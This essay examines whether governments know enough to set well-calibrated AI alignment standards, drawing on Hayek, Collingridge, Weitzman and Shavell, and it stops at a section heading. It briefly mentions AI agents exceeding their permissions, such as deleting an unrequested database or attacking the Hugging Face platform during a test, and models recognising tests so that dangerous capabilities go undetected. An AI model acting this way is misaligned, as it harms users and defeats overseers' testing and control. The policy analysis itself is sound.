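# Can Governments Set Well-Calibrated AI Alignment Standards? The Knowledge Problem in Regulating AI Safety

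## What a well-calibrated safety standard is, and what a regulator would need to know

An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend and stays within the authority they give it. A coding agent that finishes its task by deleting a database nobody asked it to touch is misaligned, even if its code is good. An alignment standard is a binding or voluntary requirement that an inspector, a court or a customer can use to judge a model or its developer on alignment. Governments have been writing requirements of this general kind since about 2023, but they face a knowledge problem. To write a good rule, a regulator needs to know what makes a model safe, how to test for it and how much safety is worth its cost, and it may lack that knowledge and have no way to get it.

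Most proposals aim at frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops in 2023, noted that some people instead use "frontier" for any model above a set level of risk. A rule based on relative capability stops covering a dangerous model once better ones overtake it. A rule based on a set level of risk would still cover that model, but the rule-maker would have to measure risk, which is most of the difficulty. Toner and Fist thought the definition based on relative capability was more feasible. However, capabilities remain available after the frontier moves past them, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

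Legislatures set the most general requirements. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Agencies fill in detail through regulations. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publish technical specifications that firms may follow or ignore. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules* that requirements grow more specific at each of these levels. They also show that voluntary standards can have legal effect. In the EU, a firm that follows a standard from an appointed body is presumed to comply with the law.

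Government test institutes are a newer kind of body. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a US Commerce Department centre examine frontier models, often before release, but neither is a regulator. The US centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies was legally required to heed the centre's findings.

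### Two errors, and how a rule can make both

A standard can let through an unsafe model, which is a false approval, or it can block or burden a safe one, which is a false restriction. A well-calibrated standard is one whose strictness matches the risk, so that tightening or loosening it would do more harm than good. In a simplified form that treats every model as either safe or unsafe, the expected loss per model from a standard of strictness $s$ is

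$$L(s) = p \cdot a(s) \cdot A + (1-p) \cdot b(s) \cdot B$$

Here $p$ is the share of models that are unsafe, $a(s)$ is the chance that the standard passes an unsafe model, $b(s)$ is the chance that it stops a safe one, and $A$ and $B$ are the harms from these two errors, respectively. Tightening the standard lowers $a$ and raises $b$. The well-calibrated standard is the one that minimizes $L$.

Suppose developers submit 100 models, five of them unsafe, and the standard passes two unsafe models and blocks ten safe ones. A stricter standard would pass one unsafe model and block twenty safe ones. The change prevents one false approval but adds ten false restrictions, so it is worthwhile only if a false approval does more than ten times the harm of a false restriction. A regulator of a long-established product might estimate all of these quantities from its records. But there are few frontier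 models, there is no agreed count of the unsafe ones, and the harm from a false approval could range from a lost file to a catastrophe.

Timing makes it harder to calibrate a standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data leaves people exposed to risk.

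The formula considers only how strict a rule is, but a rule can also target the wrong thing, and then it can produce both errors together. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate through zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban may stop developers from finding and correcting the bias. The International Center for Law & Economics, in a comment that warns against technology-specific AI rules, calls such cases "targeting errors". An alignment rule could have the same problem. A ban on models that write about deception would obstruct novelists and fraud investigators, and would do nothing about an agent that quietly exceeds its permissions. Loosening the ban would obstruct fewer people and tightening it would obstruct more, but neither would stop the agent. The regulator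 would need a different rule, and to find one it would have to know where the danger comes from.

### Four forms a rule can take

How much a regulator must know depends a good deal on how it writes the rule.

| Form of rule | An alignment example | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive: use this technique | Developers must train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback | That the technique works on every model the rule covers, and that it does not shut out a better one |
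| Performance: achieve this result | In a set test, an agent may exceed its permissions in no more than one run in 10,000 | A test whose results carry over to real use, and the right number |
| Management-based: analyse your risks, write a safety plan, follow it | The developer must work out how its model could exceed its permissions and plan against it | How to tell a serious analysis from a paper exercise |
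| Principle-based: meet a general duty | Frontier models must be safe and secure | Whether a particular developer's conduct was good enough |

Most of this follows the logic of the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, which classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one pathway to harm or the whole problem. A prescriptive rule requires a means on one pathway, and a performance standard requires an end on one pathway. A management-based rule requires planning, which is a means, to address the whole problem. The general duty comes closest to requiring an end for the whole problem. The distinction between performance-based, management-based and principle-based regulation is worth keeping here because the three make different demands on a regulator, although Schuett and colleagues report that some scholars treat them as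 near-synonyms.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique in the prescriptive example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A law requiring it would limit developers to one method, and a model could complete this training and still act outside its authority.

A performance standard avoids that problem by leaving the method open, but the regulator must be able to measure the result. This is often feasible for a narrow product. Coglianese and Crum, for example, see no obstacle to holding an AI-assisted car brake to the ordinary braking test, but a general-purpose model has no single function to test. A tester would also need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than one run in 10,000, and those runs count only if the agent behaves in the test as it does in use. *Regulating Multifunctionality*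 (2025) cites the difficulty of monitoring and enforcement as a reason to doubt performance standards for such models, and favours management-based rules, partly because of their record in other industries.

Looser standards mostly postpone the need for knowledge. Schuett and colleagues observe that a government can draft a principle before anyone knows what conduct would satisfy it. Developers, who are more likely to have the expertise, then have to work that out. But they get less legal certainty, and enforcement costs more because someone has to judge each case. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles under close oversight, urgently building up regulators' capacity, and moving towards specific rules as practice matures. They state that this advice assumes regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If a regulator cannot assess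 those practices either, developers are left to judge their own compliance.

### Five gaps in knowledge

The phrase "knowledge problem" runs together five gaps that have different remedies.

Nobody yet has some of the knowledge a regulator would need. The Singapore Consensus lists among the open research problems tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In the formula, neither the regulator nor the developer knows $a(s)$. The gap is narrower for some hazards. The Singapore Consensus calls the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse material comparatively mature, and held back partly by a lack of standardisation and adoption. It also judges that existing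 methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A standard that made careless developers do what careful ones already do would require no new research.

Other knowledge exists inside the companies, such as what went into the training data, what internal tests found and which safeguards failed. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that this information asymmetry creates a "dangerous dynamic" in which a few self-interested firms know the risks and legislators rely on them for expertise. Disclosure can narrow the gap. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, proposed a registry of large models, and Toner and Fist outlined what developers could be required to report to it: training compute, key facts about data and architecture, test results and security practices. Access to the models also helps. In May 2026, CAISI announced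 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had done more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none, which shows evaluators more than the public product would. These arrangements are voluntary, so their reach depends on what the developers agree to.

A reporting duty works only for knowledge that people can write down, and much of the know-how of building a model is hard to write down and spread across many engineers. Coglianese and Crum describe how the arrangement of a network, its tuning, and the way engineers prepare, shuffle and split the data can all change what a model does. An engineer may recognise that a training run is going wrong without being able to state the rule she is applying. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could collect this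 kind of knowledge. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* concludes that regulators will almost surely never have the capacity to write prescriptive rules telling firms exactly how to design and train their algorithms.

A regulator's knowledge also goes out of date, so a rule based on everything relevant when it was published could be wrong a year later. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. An increase that large changes how much harm a false approval can do, and it could happen between the drafting of a rule and its entry into force. Legislation usually takes longest to amend, as Schuett and colleagues note, and voluntary standards can also be slow to change when many parties have to agree.

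The last gap concerns values. Research can estimate how much a model raises an attacker's odds of success, or how often an agent exceeds its permissions, but it cannot establish what frequency a society should tolerate or who should bear the harm. The ten-to-one ratio in the worked example combines a forecast of damage with a decision about how much prevented harm is worth a delayed or forbidden product. The Singapore contributors are asking for both when they call for "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". Stanford HAI similarly argues that nobody can turn terms such as "dangerous capabilities" and "fairness" into working definitions without taking a position on values. Developers' superior information gives them no special claim to make these decisions, and they may well accept more risk than the public would.

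Hiring experts helps most with information asymmetry. A specialist can interpret test logs that a generalist could not, provided that law or agreement gives the specialist access to them. Recruitment also brings in some know-how. Transformer reports, for example, that Paul Christiano, formerly head of model alignment at OpenAI, leads AI safety work at the US centre. Such recruits' knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave the laboratory, so a government would need a steady supply of them and a legal procedure fast enough to act on what they know. Government scientists can also work on unsolved problems, though they may not solve them. They can tell a minister what a given level of strictness would probably cost and prevent, but how much risk to accept remains a political decision.

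### What the kinds of evidence can show

Arguments about dispersed knowledge can show which tasks regulators cannot do, but not how much damage the resulting errors cause. Economic models make the trade-off explicit but depend on quantities that nobody has measured for AI. The histories of aircraft, nuclear power, medicines and banking show what standards did in practice, though the hazards in those fields differ from AI in important ways. A test can prove that a model misbehaves, but a pass is weaker evidence that it behaves well, especially if the model recognised the test. Staffing data and surveys show whether governments have experts and whether those experts agree, though experts can agree and still be wrong. AI rules already in force have a short record, which is better evidence of how quickly they become outdated than of how much harm they prevent. The decisions of 2026 show what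 governments knew when they acted, but not what would have happened had they chosen otherwise. Studies of management-based rules and audits measure how well regulators can use firms' knowledge, which does not help when the firms lack the knowledge too.

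## The argument that regulators cannot know enough, and the replies

The best-known argument that a central authority cannot know enough comes from a dispute about socialism. Around 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a society without market prices could not calculate how to use its resources, and other economists replied that a planning board could. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that the harder problem was collecting the facts for the calculation, which no board could ever do. His article does not discuss safety rules, but many critics of AI regulation start from it.

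### Hayek's argument

1. If one mind knew every resource, technique and preference, using resources well would be a problem of pure logic. But no mind knows all this. Separate people hold fragments of the knowledge, and the fragments often contradict each other.
2. Some of these fragments are scientific. Hayek concedes that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. The rest is knowledge of particular times and places. A shipper, for example, knows which steamer is about to sail half empty.
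3. Circumstances change every day, so a plan based on last month's facts will be wrong in many small ways.
4. Local knowledge does not survive the trip to the centre. To compile statistics, an authority has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences.
5. The decision should therefore go to the "man on the spot". He knows little about the rest of the economy, but prices tell him what he needs. When tin becomes scarce its price rises, and users economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

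The first four steps of Hayek's argument give reasons to expect a central board to decide badly. He also needs the fifth, in which the people on the spot get information about everyone else through prices, to conclude that they would decide better.

### The argument applied to AI

The fullest current version for AI comes from Jeffrey Depp, senior counsel at the Committee for Justice, a legal advocacy group in Washington. His *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that government cannot regulate AI effectively. The Committee for Justice has summarised the article under the same title, so the two organisations did not reach the argument independently. The summary adds that Depp does not want a regulatory vacuum.

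In *Certified Uncertain* (September 2026), Depp argues that much of the knowledge a safety regulator would need does not exist until people use a model. A hospital, a bank and a criminal will each combine the same model with different data, tools and permissions, and a weakness may come from a customer's workflow or a third party's plug-in. Drawing on the economist Israel Kirzner, Depp argues that rival firms discover better safety techniques by trying different designs, whereas a regulator can only require techniques that people already know. He also objects to a single threshold for all frontier models, because a further safeguard might be justified for an agent with access to critical infrastructure but wasteful for a coding assistant confined to a disposable sandbox.

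The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* reaches a similar conclusion solely from the lack of knowledge about AI. Developers do not know what AI will be good for or what might go wrong with it, and the institute sees no reason to think officials know better. It would leave AI to market experiment and general laws, such as those against killing and libel.

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, relies on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. An insurer, for example, can measure risk from years of claims by lorry drivers. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) counted 767 uses of "risk" in the EU AI Act and 101 in the US executive order of October 2023. The order never mentions uncertainty, and the Act mentions it only in the legal sense.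 Howell argues that both rest on the assumption that developers can identify the dangers and plan against them. Under such rules, a firm could file complete risk-management documents for a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Howell gives the example of an early road-safety rule that required a man with a flag to walk in front of a car. Lawmakers limited speed because runaway horses had hurt people, although an engine was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch for the flag and were unprepared for fast cars once the flag was gone.

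Howell's conclusion is milder than Depp's, since she mainly wants regulators who understand the industries that use AI and can exercise judgement under uncertainty. But she also offers a reassurance that fits badly with her premise, citing a Stanford count of 123 harmful incidents in 2023 as a minute share of all uses of AI. Past frequencies help to estimate risk in Knight's sense, which is measurable. If nobody can measure the danger, a low count in 2023 is little evidence about models that nobody had built yet.

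### Poor incentives as well as poor knowledge

Public-choice economists, who study how incentives shape government decisions, doubt that a regulator would use its knowledge well even if it knew enough. Depp draws on George Stigler, who argued that industries often acquire regulation and benefit most from it, and on Gordon Tullock, who explained why firms spend money seeking political privileges. He adds Thomas Sowell's point that officials make choices for others without bearing the full consequences of their mistakes. Howell thinks politicians also need to be seen doing something, whether or not they know what to do.

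The usual result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favor the firms it oversees. Suppose a mandatory audit costs $5 million. That is 0.025% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $20 billion, and half for one that earns $10 million. The large firm might welcome the audit because it keeps the small one out. Capture can therefore cause false approvals for established developers and false restrictions on new ones at once. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) combines this worry with the unreliability of technological forecasts, and concludes that law must not chase technology.

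Depp also worries that a government certificate could shield developers from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred injured patients from challenging its approved design and labelling under state law. A similar AI licence could let an unsafe model through and deny its victims a remedy. But Congress could avoid this, as Depp recommends, by stating that passing an evaluation is no defence.

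In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tabarrok (2024) argued that regulation could make AI more dangerous. He argued that governments have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, but strong reasons to build weapons and protect organised groups at home. He therefore expects government control to slow civilian AI while speeding up its military uses. He also expects other interests to redirect whatever safety campaigners achieve. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, a success of the environmental movement that he says now holds up solar farms and high-speed rail but exempts oil, gas and highways.

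One commenter under the post asked why anyone should then trust firms, which look to the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that asset prices make owners look further ahead. A farmer who exhausts his soil, for example, gets less for the farm when he retires. This gives owners a reason to avoid damaging their own property, but the farm's price need not fall if the farmer's chemicals poison a neighbour's well. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would likewise fall on people other than the AI firm's owners.

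Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that advocates of regulation know it often goes wrong but want it anyway because they expect a world without it to be worse. Richard Ngo, another commenter, distrusted that reasoning. He thought the more sweeping proposals had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism, or of leaving alignment to governments that would do it worse than companies.

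The fears of Tabarrok and Ngo are most plausible if the state takes over AI development or decides who may build AI. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal was that companies publish what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems have the intended goals and limits. Such reports might alert a defence ministry to a useful capability, but they would not give it control of a model.

### Acting too early or too late

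Waiting until regulators know more has a drawback, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

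Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe a 2010 alarm about biotechnology that later faded. A company had announced what its chief executive called the first life form to come out of a computer. Congress held a hearing, and commentators feared that amateurs would make pathogens at home. A Wilson Center study later found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Judging by what has happened so far, strict limits on amateurs in 2010 would mostly have been false restrictions, though one false alarm is weak evidence about whether the next alarm will be false.

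The *International AI Safety Report 2026* restates Collingridge's dilemma for AI as the "evidence dilemma". Both warn against waiting, but they describe different problems with regulating early. Collingridge's concern is that early regulators do not know what to control. The report's concern is that regulators who act anyway may be stuck with the rules they make, because rules can become entrenched just as technologies can.

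Late control may be impossible for some AI models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to monitor and easy to reverse. This advice counts equally against creating a licensing agency that would be hard to abolish and releasing a model that nobody can withdraw. A reporting duty with an expiry date is easier to monitor and to reverse than either.

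### Rules that miss their own goals

More knowledge of the technology would only partly solve the problem that Guha and colleagues describe. They argue that AI regulation has its own alignment problem, which consists of regulatory mismatch, where a rule fails to reduce the harm it was meant to address, and value conflict, where a rule serves one aim at the expense of another without its drafters noticing.

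Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their example of mismatch. In 2023 a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots for an hour and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on making them. Commentators called for licensing language models or restricting open ones. Guha and colleagues browsed Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. They also note that a smaller model of a different kind had designed known chemical warfare agents in under six hours. If the chatbots added little, a licence for language models would burden developers without much reducing the danger, and controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more. However, this comparison used the chatbots of 2023, so it doesn't show how much later models add.

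A rule can also require something that engineers disagree about how to do. Guha and colleagues give the example of a law requiring every AI system to explain its predictions. The most advanced systems are hard to explain with current methods, researchers disagree about which method to use, and requiring explanations may make a model less accurate. Another popular proposal is to watermark AI-written text, but the same article reports heavy dispute over whether this can be done reliably.

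Making a rule concrete exposes conflicts between values. "Fairness" has several mathematical definitions, some of which are incompatible. A developer that wants to measure racial bias needs data on race, which a privacy rule may discourage it from keeping. An alignment standard would raise similar conflicts. To check that an agent stays within its authority, a developer might log everything the agent does, including what it reads in users' confidential files. Requiring the agent to ask permission before each step would make it safer but much less useful. If a legislature asks only for AI that is safe, private and useful, it leaves these choices to whoever writes the tests.

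Guha and colleagues still see a role for government. They recommend rules that reduce information asymmetry, such as a duty to report adverse events, and government oversight of private auditors. They advise against creating a new AI super-agency and against assuming that private bodies can easily turn principles into value-neutral tests.

### What prices leave out

The most important reply to Hayek's modern followers is that the price of using a model reflects what customers will pay and what computing costs, but carries almost no information about externalities, the damage the model could do to people who neither built it nor bought it. If a marketing firm rents an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital had no part in the sale. The developer and the marketing firm may both be "on the spot", but they have no price that reflects the harm to the hospital.

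Hayek knew that prices have this limit. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that factory smoke and noise harm people outside the bargain, so something must substitute for the price mechanism. He also accepted bans on poisonous substances as compatible with competition. His 1945 article opposes a board that directs production, and applying it to a rule that limits harm to outsiders requires a further argument. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a Chicago-trained economist who had written a free-market textbook, goes further and argues that the particular weaknesses of markets make them poorly suited to handling existential risk from AI.

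Depp's answer in *Only Markets Can Regulate AI* is that users, business customers and reputation discipline developers. This should work for the part of alignment that customers experience. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, for example, its developer will lose some business. For harm to third parties, *Certified Uncertain* relies on insurers, who can charge more for dangerous practices, and courts, which can make careless developers pay damages.

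Insurance and liability put a price on some harm to outsiders, but an insurer needs a record of losses, and frontier models have a short one. Depp also rejects strict liability, which would make a developer pay without proof of negligence, and prefers to assign liability by fault and foreseeability. A court that applies a fault rule has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. That is a principle-based safety standard, so the judge who sets it faces the knowledge problem too, though with a concrete case and the parties' evidence to work from. However, the judgment comes after the harm, and a firm cannot pay damages that exceed its assets, a limit that economists have also derived formally.

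### When the developer does not know either

AI developers often know less about their own models than Hayek's shipper knows about which steamers are half empty. Howell writes that even insiders are still learning what their systems can do, and Depp says that OpenAI's designers had not anticipated the failure in July 2026, when their agents attacked the Hugging Face platform during a test. Their ignorance weakens both the case for having a regulator design models and the case for leaving safety to developers because they know best.

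The argument then has to rest on discovery, as Depp's version does. Competing firms try things, some of them fail, and everyone learns. For this to work, the failures must be small enough to survive, someone must notice them, and other firms must hear about them. Failures of a coding assistant are usually small enough, but those of an agent with access to a power grid might not be. It is also doubtful that other firms will hear about a failure that embarrasses the firm responsible. Depp praises OpenAI for inviting outside investigators in and sharing extensive data with them, but a firm that prefers silence could leave its rivals to repeat the mistake.

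The Adam Smith Institute's inference from ignorance to inaction has a separate weakness, which is that having no rule is also a choice of strictness. Every unsafe model passes and no safe one is blocked, so the expected loss per model is

$$L(\text{no rule}) = p \cdot A$$

or the share of unsafe models times the harm from a false approval. Compared with no rule, the looser standard in the earlier example prevents three false approvals and adds ten false restrictions. It is worth having if a false approval does more than about 3.3 times the harm of a false restriction. Someone who says that nobody can know this ratio cannot also know that it is below 3.3.

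Two qualifications favour the institute. General law already deters some careless releases, so the true baseline is stricter than no rule at all. Waiting also brings information, which is valuable if the harm in the meantime is reversible. Neither makes inaction automatically right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* is more careful here, arguing that regulation can solve market failures and that regulators who cannot know whether a rule will work tend to regulate too little as well as too much.

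The economist Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as defending the decentralised use of knowledge in general, with markets as the means. He argues that large AI models concentrate information in a few companies, such as Google and Microsoft. An unregulated market may therefore produce the concentration that Hayek opposed, and regulation may be needed to prevent it. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025), a reply to another of Acemoglu's essays, objects that many separate firms contribute to AI's global production chain and that no state could coordinate them centrally.

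Acemoglu's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats Hayek as an objection to all regulation, but it is weaker support for alignment standards in particular. Rules on competition or control of data would address concentration more directly, and an expensive safety standard could make concentration worse. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, give a reason for public standards that does not depend on market structure. They agree that legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge, but argue that heavy reliance on self-regulation fails to hold developers to what the public demands.

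### Which rules the argument reaches

The knowledge argument is strongest against prescriptive rules. A law that requires one training method takes a decision away from engineers who can see whether the method is working, and it keeps requiring that method after someone finds a better one. Arguments about prices and externalities do not justify such a law, because even a regulator that is right to worry about outsiders can pick the wrong technique to protect them. The knowledge argument applies less strongly to Depp's main target, a licence that depends on passing a fixed test. The regulator must still know that the test predicts behaviour in use, but it need not know how to build a safe model.

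The knowledge problem affects disclosure duties much less, because a regulator does not need to know the information before requiring developers to report it. Hayek described the central problem as one of conveying dispersed knowledge to the people who need it, and a disclosure duty is one way of conveying it. The AI Disclosures Project (2025) points to US securities law, which requires companies to report material risks so that auditors, banks and journalists can check what only the company used to know. Market discipline also needs this information, because customers cannot leave a developer over a failure they never hear of, and insurers cannot price it.

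Depp would still object to compulsory disclosure, since he warns that documentation mandates can turn learning into a compliance exercise. The objection has some merit. Guha and colleagues caution that a disclosure law may demand information that nobody can collect, and that an agency needs expertise to verify what it receives. Hayek's point about statistics applies too, since a standard form will omit whatever its designers did not think to ask, and engineers cannot write down all their know-how. But requiring a bad training method is riskier than requiring a bad form, because the method could end up in every frontier model on the market, whereas the form mostly wastes time and an agency can change it the following year.

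## What economic models say about regulating with poor information

Suppose a safeguard for a frontier model costs $1 billion and might prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,000. If credible estimates of the reduction run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the expected benefit runs from $10 million, or 1% of the safeguard's cost, to $10 billion, or ten times its cost. A regulator who cannot choose between the estimates cannot say whether a rule requiring the safeguard is too strict. Real disagreement may be nearly this wide, since *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites forecasts of extreme AI risk whose 25th and 75th percentiles differ about 100-fold.

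The regulator can still work out what better information would be worth. Assuming that either the lowest or the highest estimate is right keeps the arithmetic short.

| Chance that the highest estimate is right | Expected benefit of the safeguard | Best decision without more information | Value of learning the truth first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $110 million | Do not require it | $90 million |
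| 10% | $1.009 billion | Require it, but only just | $891 million |
| 50% | $5.005 billion | Require it | $495 million |

Information is worth most when the regulator is close to indifferent between requiring a safeguard and not requiring it. If the safeguard has a 10% chance of gaining $9 billion, requiring it immediately gains $9 million on average, after subtracting the losses in the other cases. A regulator who learned the truth first would require it only when it gains $9 billion, for an average gain of $900 million. Learning the truth is therefore worth $891 million, and a study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would still be worth about $533 million.

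At the same 10% chance, the regulator is right to require the safeguard even though it is nearly useless nine times in ten. So a rule may have been well calibrated even if it required an expensive safeguard that prevented nothing.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, doubt that anyone can yet do this sum for frontier AI. Knight's uncertainty concerns known events with unknown odds, but with frontier AI analysts cannot list the events. With a new drug, doctors know what liver damage looks like and need only learn how often it occurs. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate their likelihood and cost. The US terrorism insurance programme does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over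 Atlanta. The method would at least give regulators specific harms to argue about, although an underwriter's figure for something that has never happened is still mostly judgement.

### Fixing a price or fixing a quantity

A regulator who knows firms' costs only roughly can fix a price, such as a tax on each tonne of pollution, or a quantity, such as a cap on tonnes. Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, explains that a price fixes the cost of the last unit of compliance but leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a quantity fixes the amount but leaves that cost uncertain. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each option does less damage than the other.

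In Weitzman's model a firm supplies an amount $q$ of something useful, such as clean air, at a cost $C(q)$ and with a benefit to society of $B(q)$. The firm knows its costs, but the regulator knows them only with some error. Under a quantity rule, the firm supplies the set amount whatever it costs. Under a price, it supplies more until the cost of one more unit equals the price, so it supplies too little if its costs are higher than the regulator thought. The advantage of a price over a quantity is then approximately

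$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2(C'')^2}\,(B'' + C'')$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. $C''$ (positive) is the rate at which marginal cost rises, and $B''$ (negative) is the rate at which marginal benefit falls. Prices do better if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, and quantities do better in the reverse case. A larger error increases the advantage of the better instrument but does not change which one is better. Uncertainty about benefits does not affect the comparison if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs.

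Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. It is better to order the flights than to offer airlines a price for each one. Offering a price would be efficient in the usual sense, but too few planes might turn up and people would die.

Some AI harms grow roughly in proportion to the number of careless acts. If agents delete customers' files, the hundredth deletion does about as much damage as the first, so a charge per incident would work reasonably well. Other harms may have a threshold. If slightly weaker safeguards would let attackers take over a power grid, a fixed minimum standard is safer than a charge, which developers might choose to pay instead of strengthening their safeguards. Weitzman also found that the case for prices gets stronger as the number of producers whose costs vary independently grows. That case is weaker for frontier AI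 because there are only a few developers and they use similar technology.

A tax does not avoid the knowledge problem. Weitzman, who cites Hayek on dispersed knowledge, points out that in principle, choosing the right price takes exactly the same information as choosing the right quantity.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the regulator can measure $q$ at all. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines, where inspectors can hardly measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground but can easily check whether the mine has installed a given technology. Alignment, like seepage, is hard to measure. Training compute is easier to count, but it isn't a measure of safety. Regulators may therefore prefer prescriptive rules because they can check compliance, even though the knowledge argument is strongest against those rules.

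### Liability or safety rules

Liability works like a price that the firm pays after the harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or direct regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

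Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works best when the firm knows more than the regulator. Frontier developers know more about their own models than governments do. A government might know more about who wants to misuse a model, or learn more by testing several developers' models side by side. If neither knows how likely a failure is, comparing their knowledge favours neither liability nor regulation.

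Liability can give a developer too little reason to prevent a catastrophe if the developer can't pay for all the harm. Suppose the developer in the opening example could lose at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. Society would want the $1 billion safeguard if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,000. The developer would gain from it only if the reduction were more than 1 in 100, because it would never pay the other $900 billion in damages. At the highest credible estimate of the reduction, the developer would only break even, so it could have no financial reason to buy the safeguard even if courts worked perfectly. A company with $1 trillion to lose would have the right incentive here, though not for a larger catastrophe.

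The chance of a lawsuit depends on the type of harm. A customer knows whom to sue if an AI agent deletes their database. But if someone uses a downloaded copy of a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never identify the attacker and may struggle to prove that the model made a difference.

Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation. Shavell (2012) notes that courts applying a negligence rule examine a firm's behaviour only after harm has occurred, whereas regulators must check it whether or not harm occurs. Courts can therefore examine behaviour in more detail. But there are so few frontier developers to inspect that the saving is small compared with the potential harms.

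Together, the four conditions favour liability for ordinary losses to customers and direct regulation for catastrophes. Shavell similarly thought that serious hazards to health or the environment in older industries called for direct constraints.

A government could instead try to repair liability by requiring developers to hold enough assets or insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements can improve decisions but may also keep out firms that ought to operate but have few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to strengthen incentives to take care if insurers can observe how careful the firm is, and can weaken them if insurers cannot. An insurer that cannot tell a well-aligned model from a badly aligned one lacks the same information as the regulator.

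Schwartzstein and Shleifer built a model in which courts, like regulators, can misjudge whether a precaution is worthwhile. They find that letting regulatory approval block lawsuits can be efficient if the activity's benefit to society exceeds the harm expected from too few precautions. This partly answers Depp's objection to certificates that shield developers, but only where somebody can compare that benefit with that harm. Fear of liability can discourage useful products. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Some of that fall was presumably a false restriction, though a count of patents cannot show how much.

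### Menus that make firms reveal what they know

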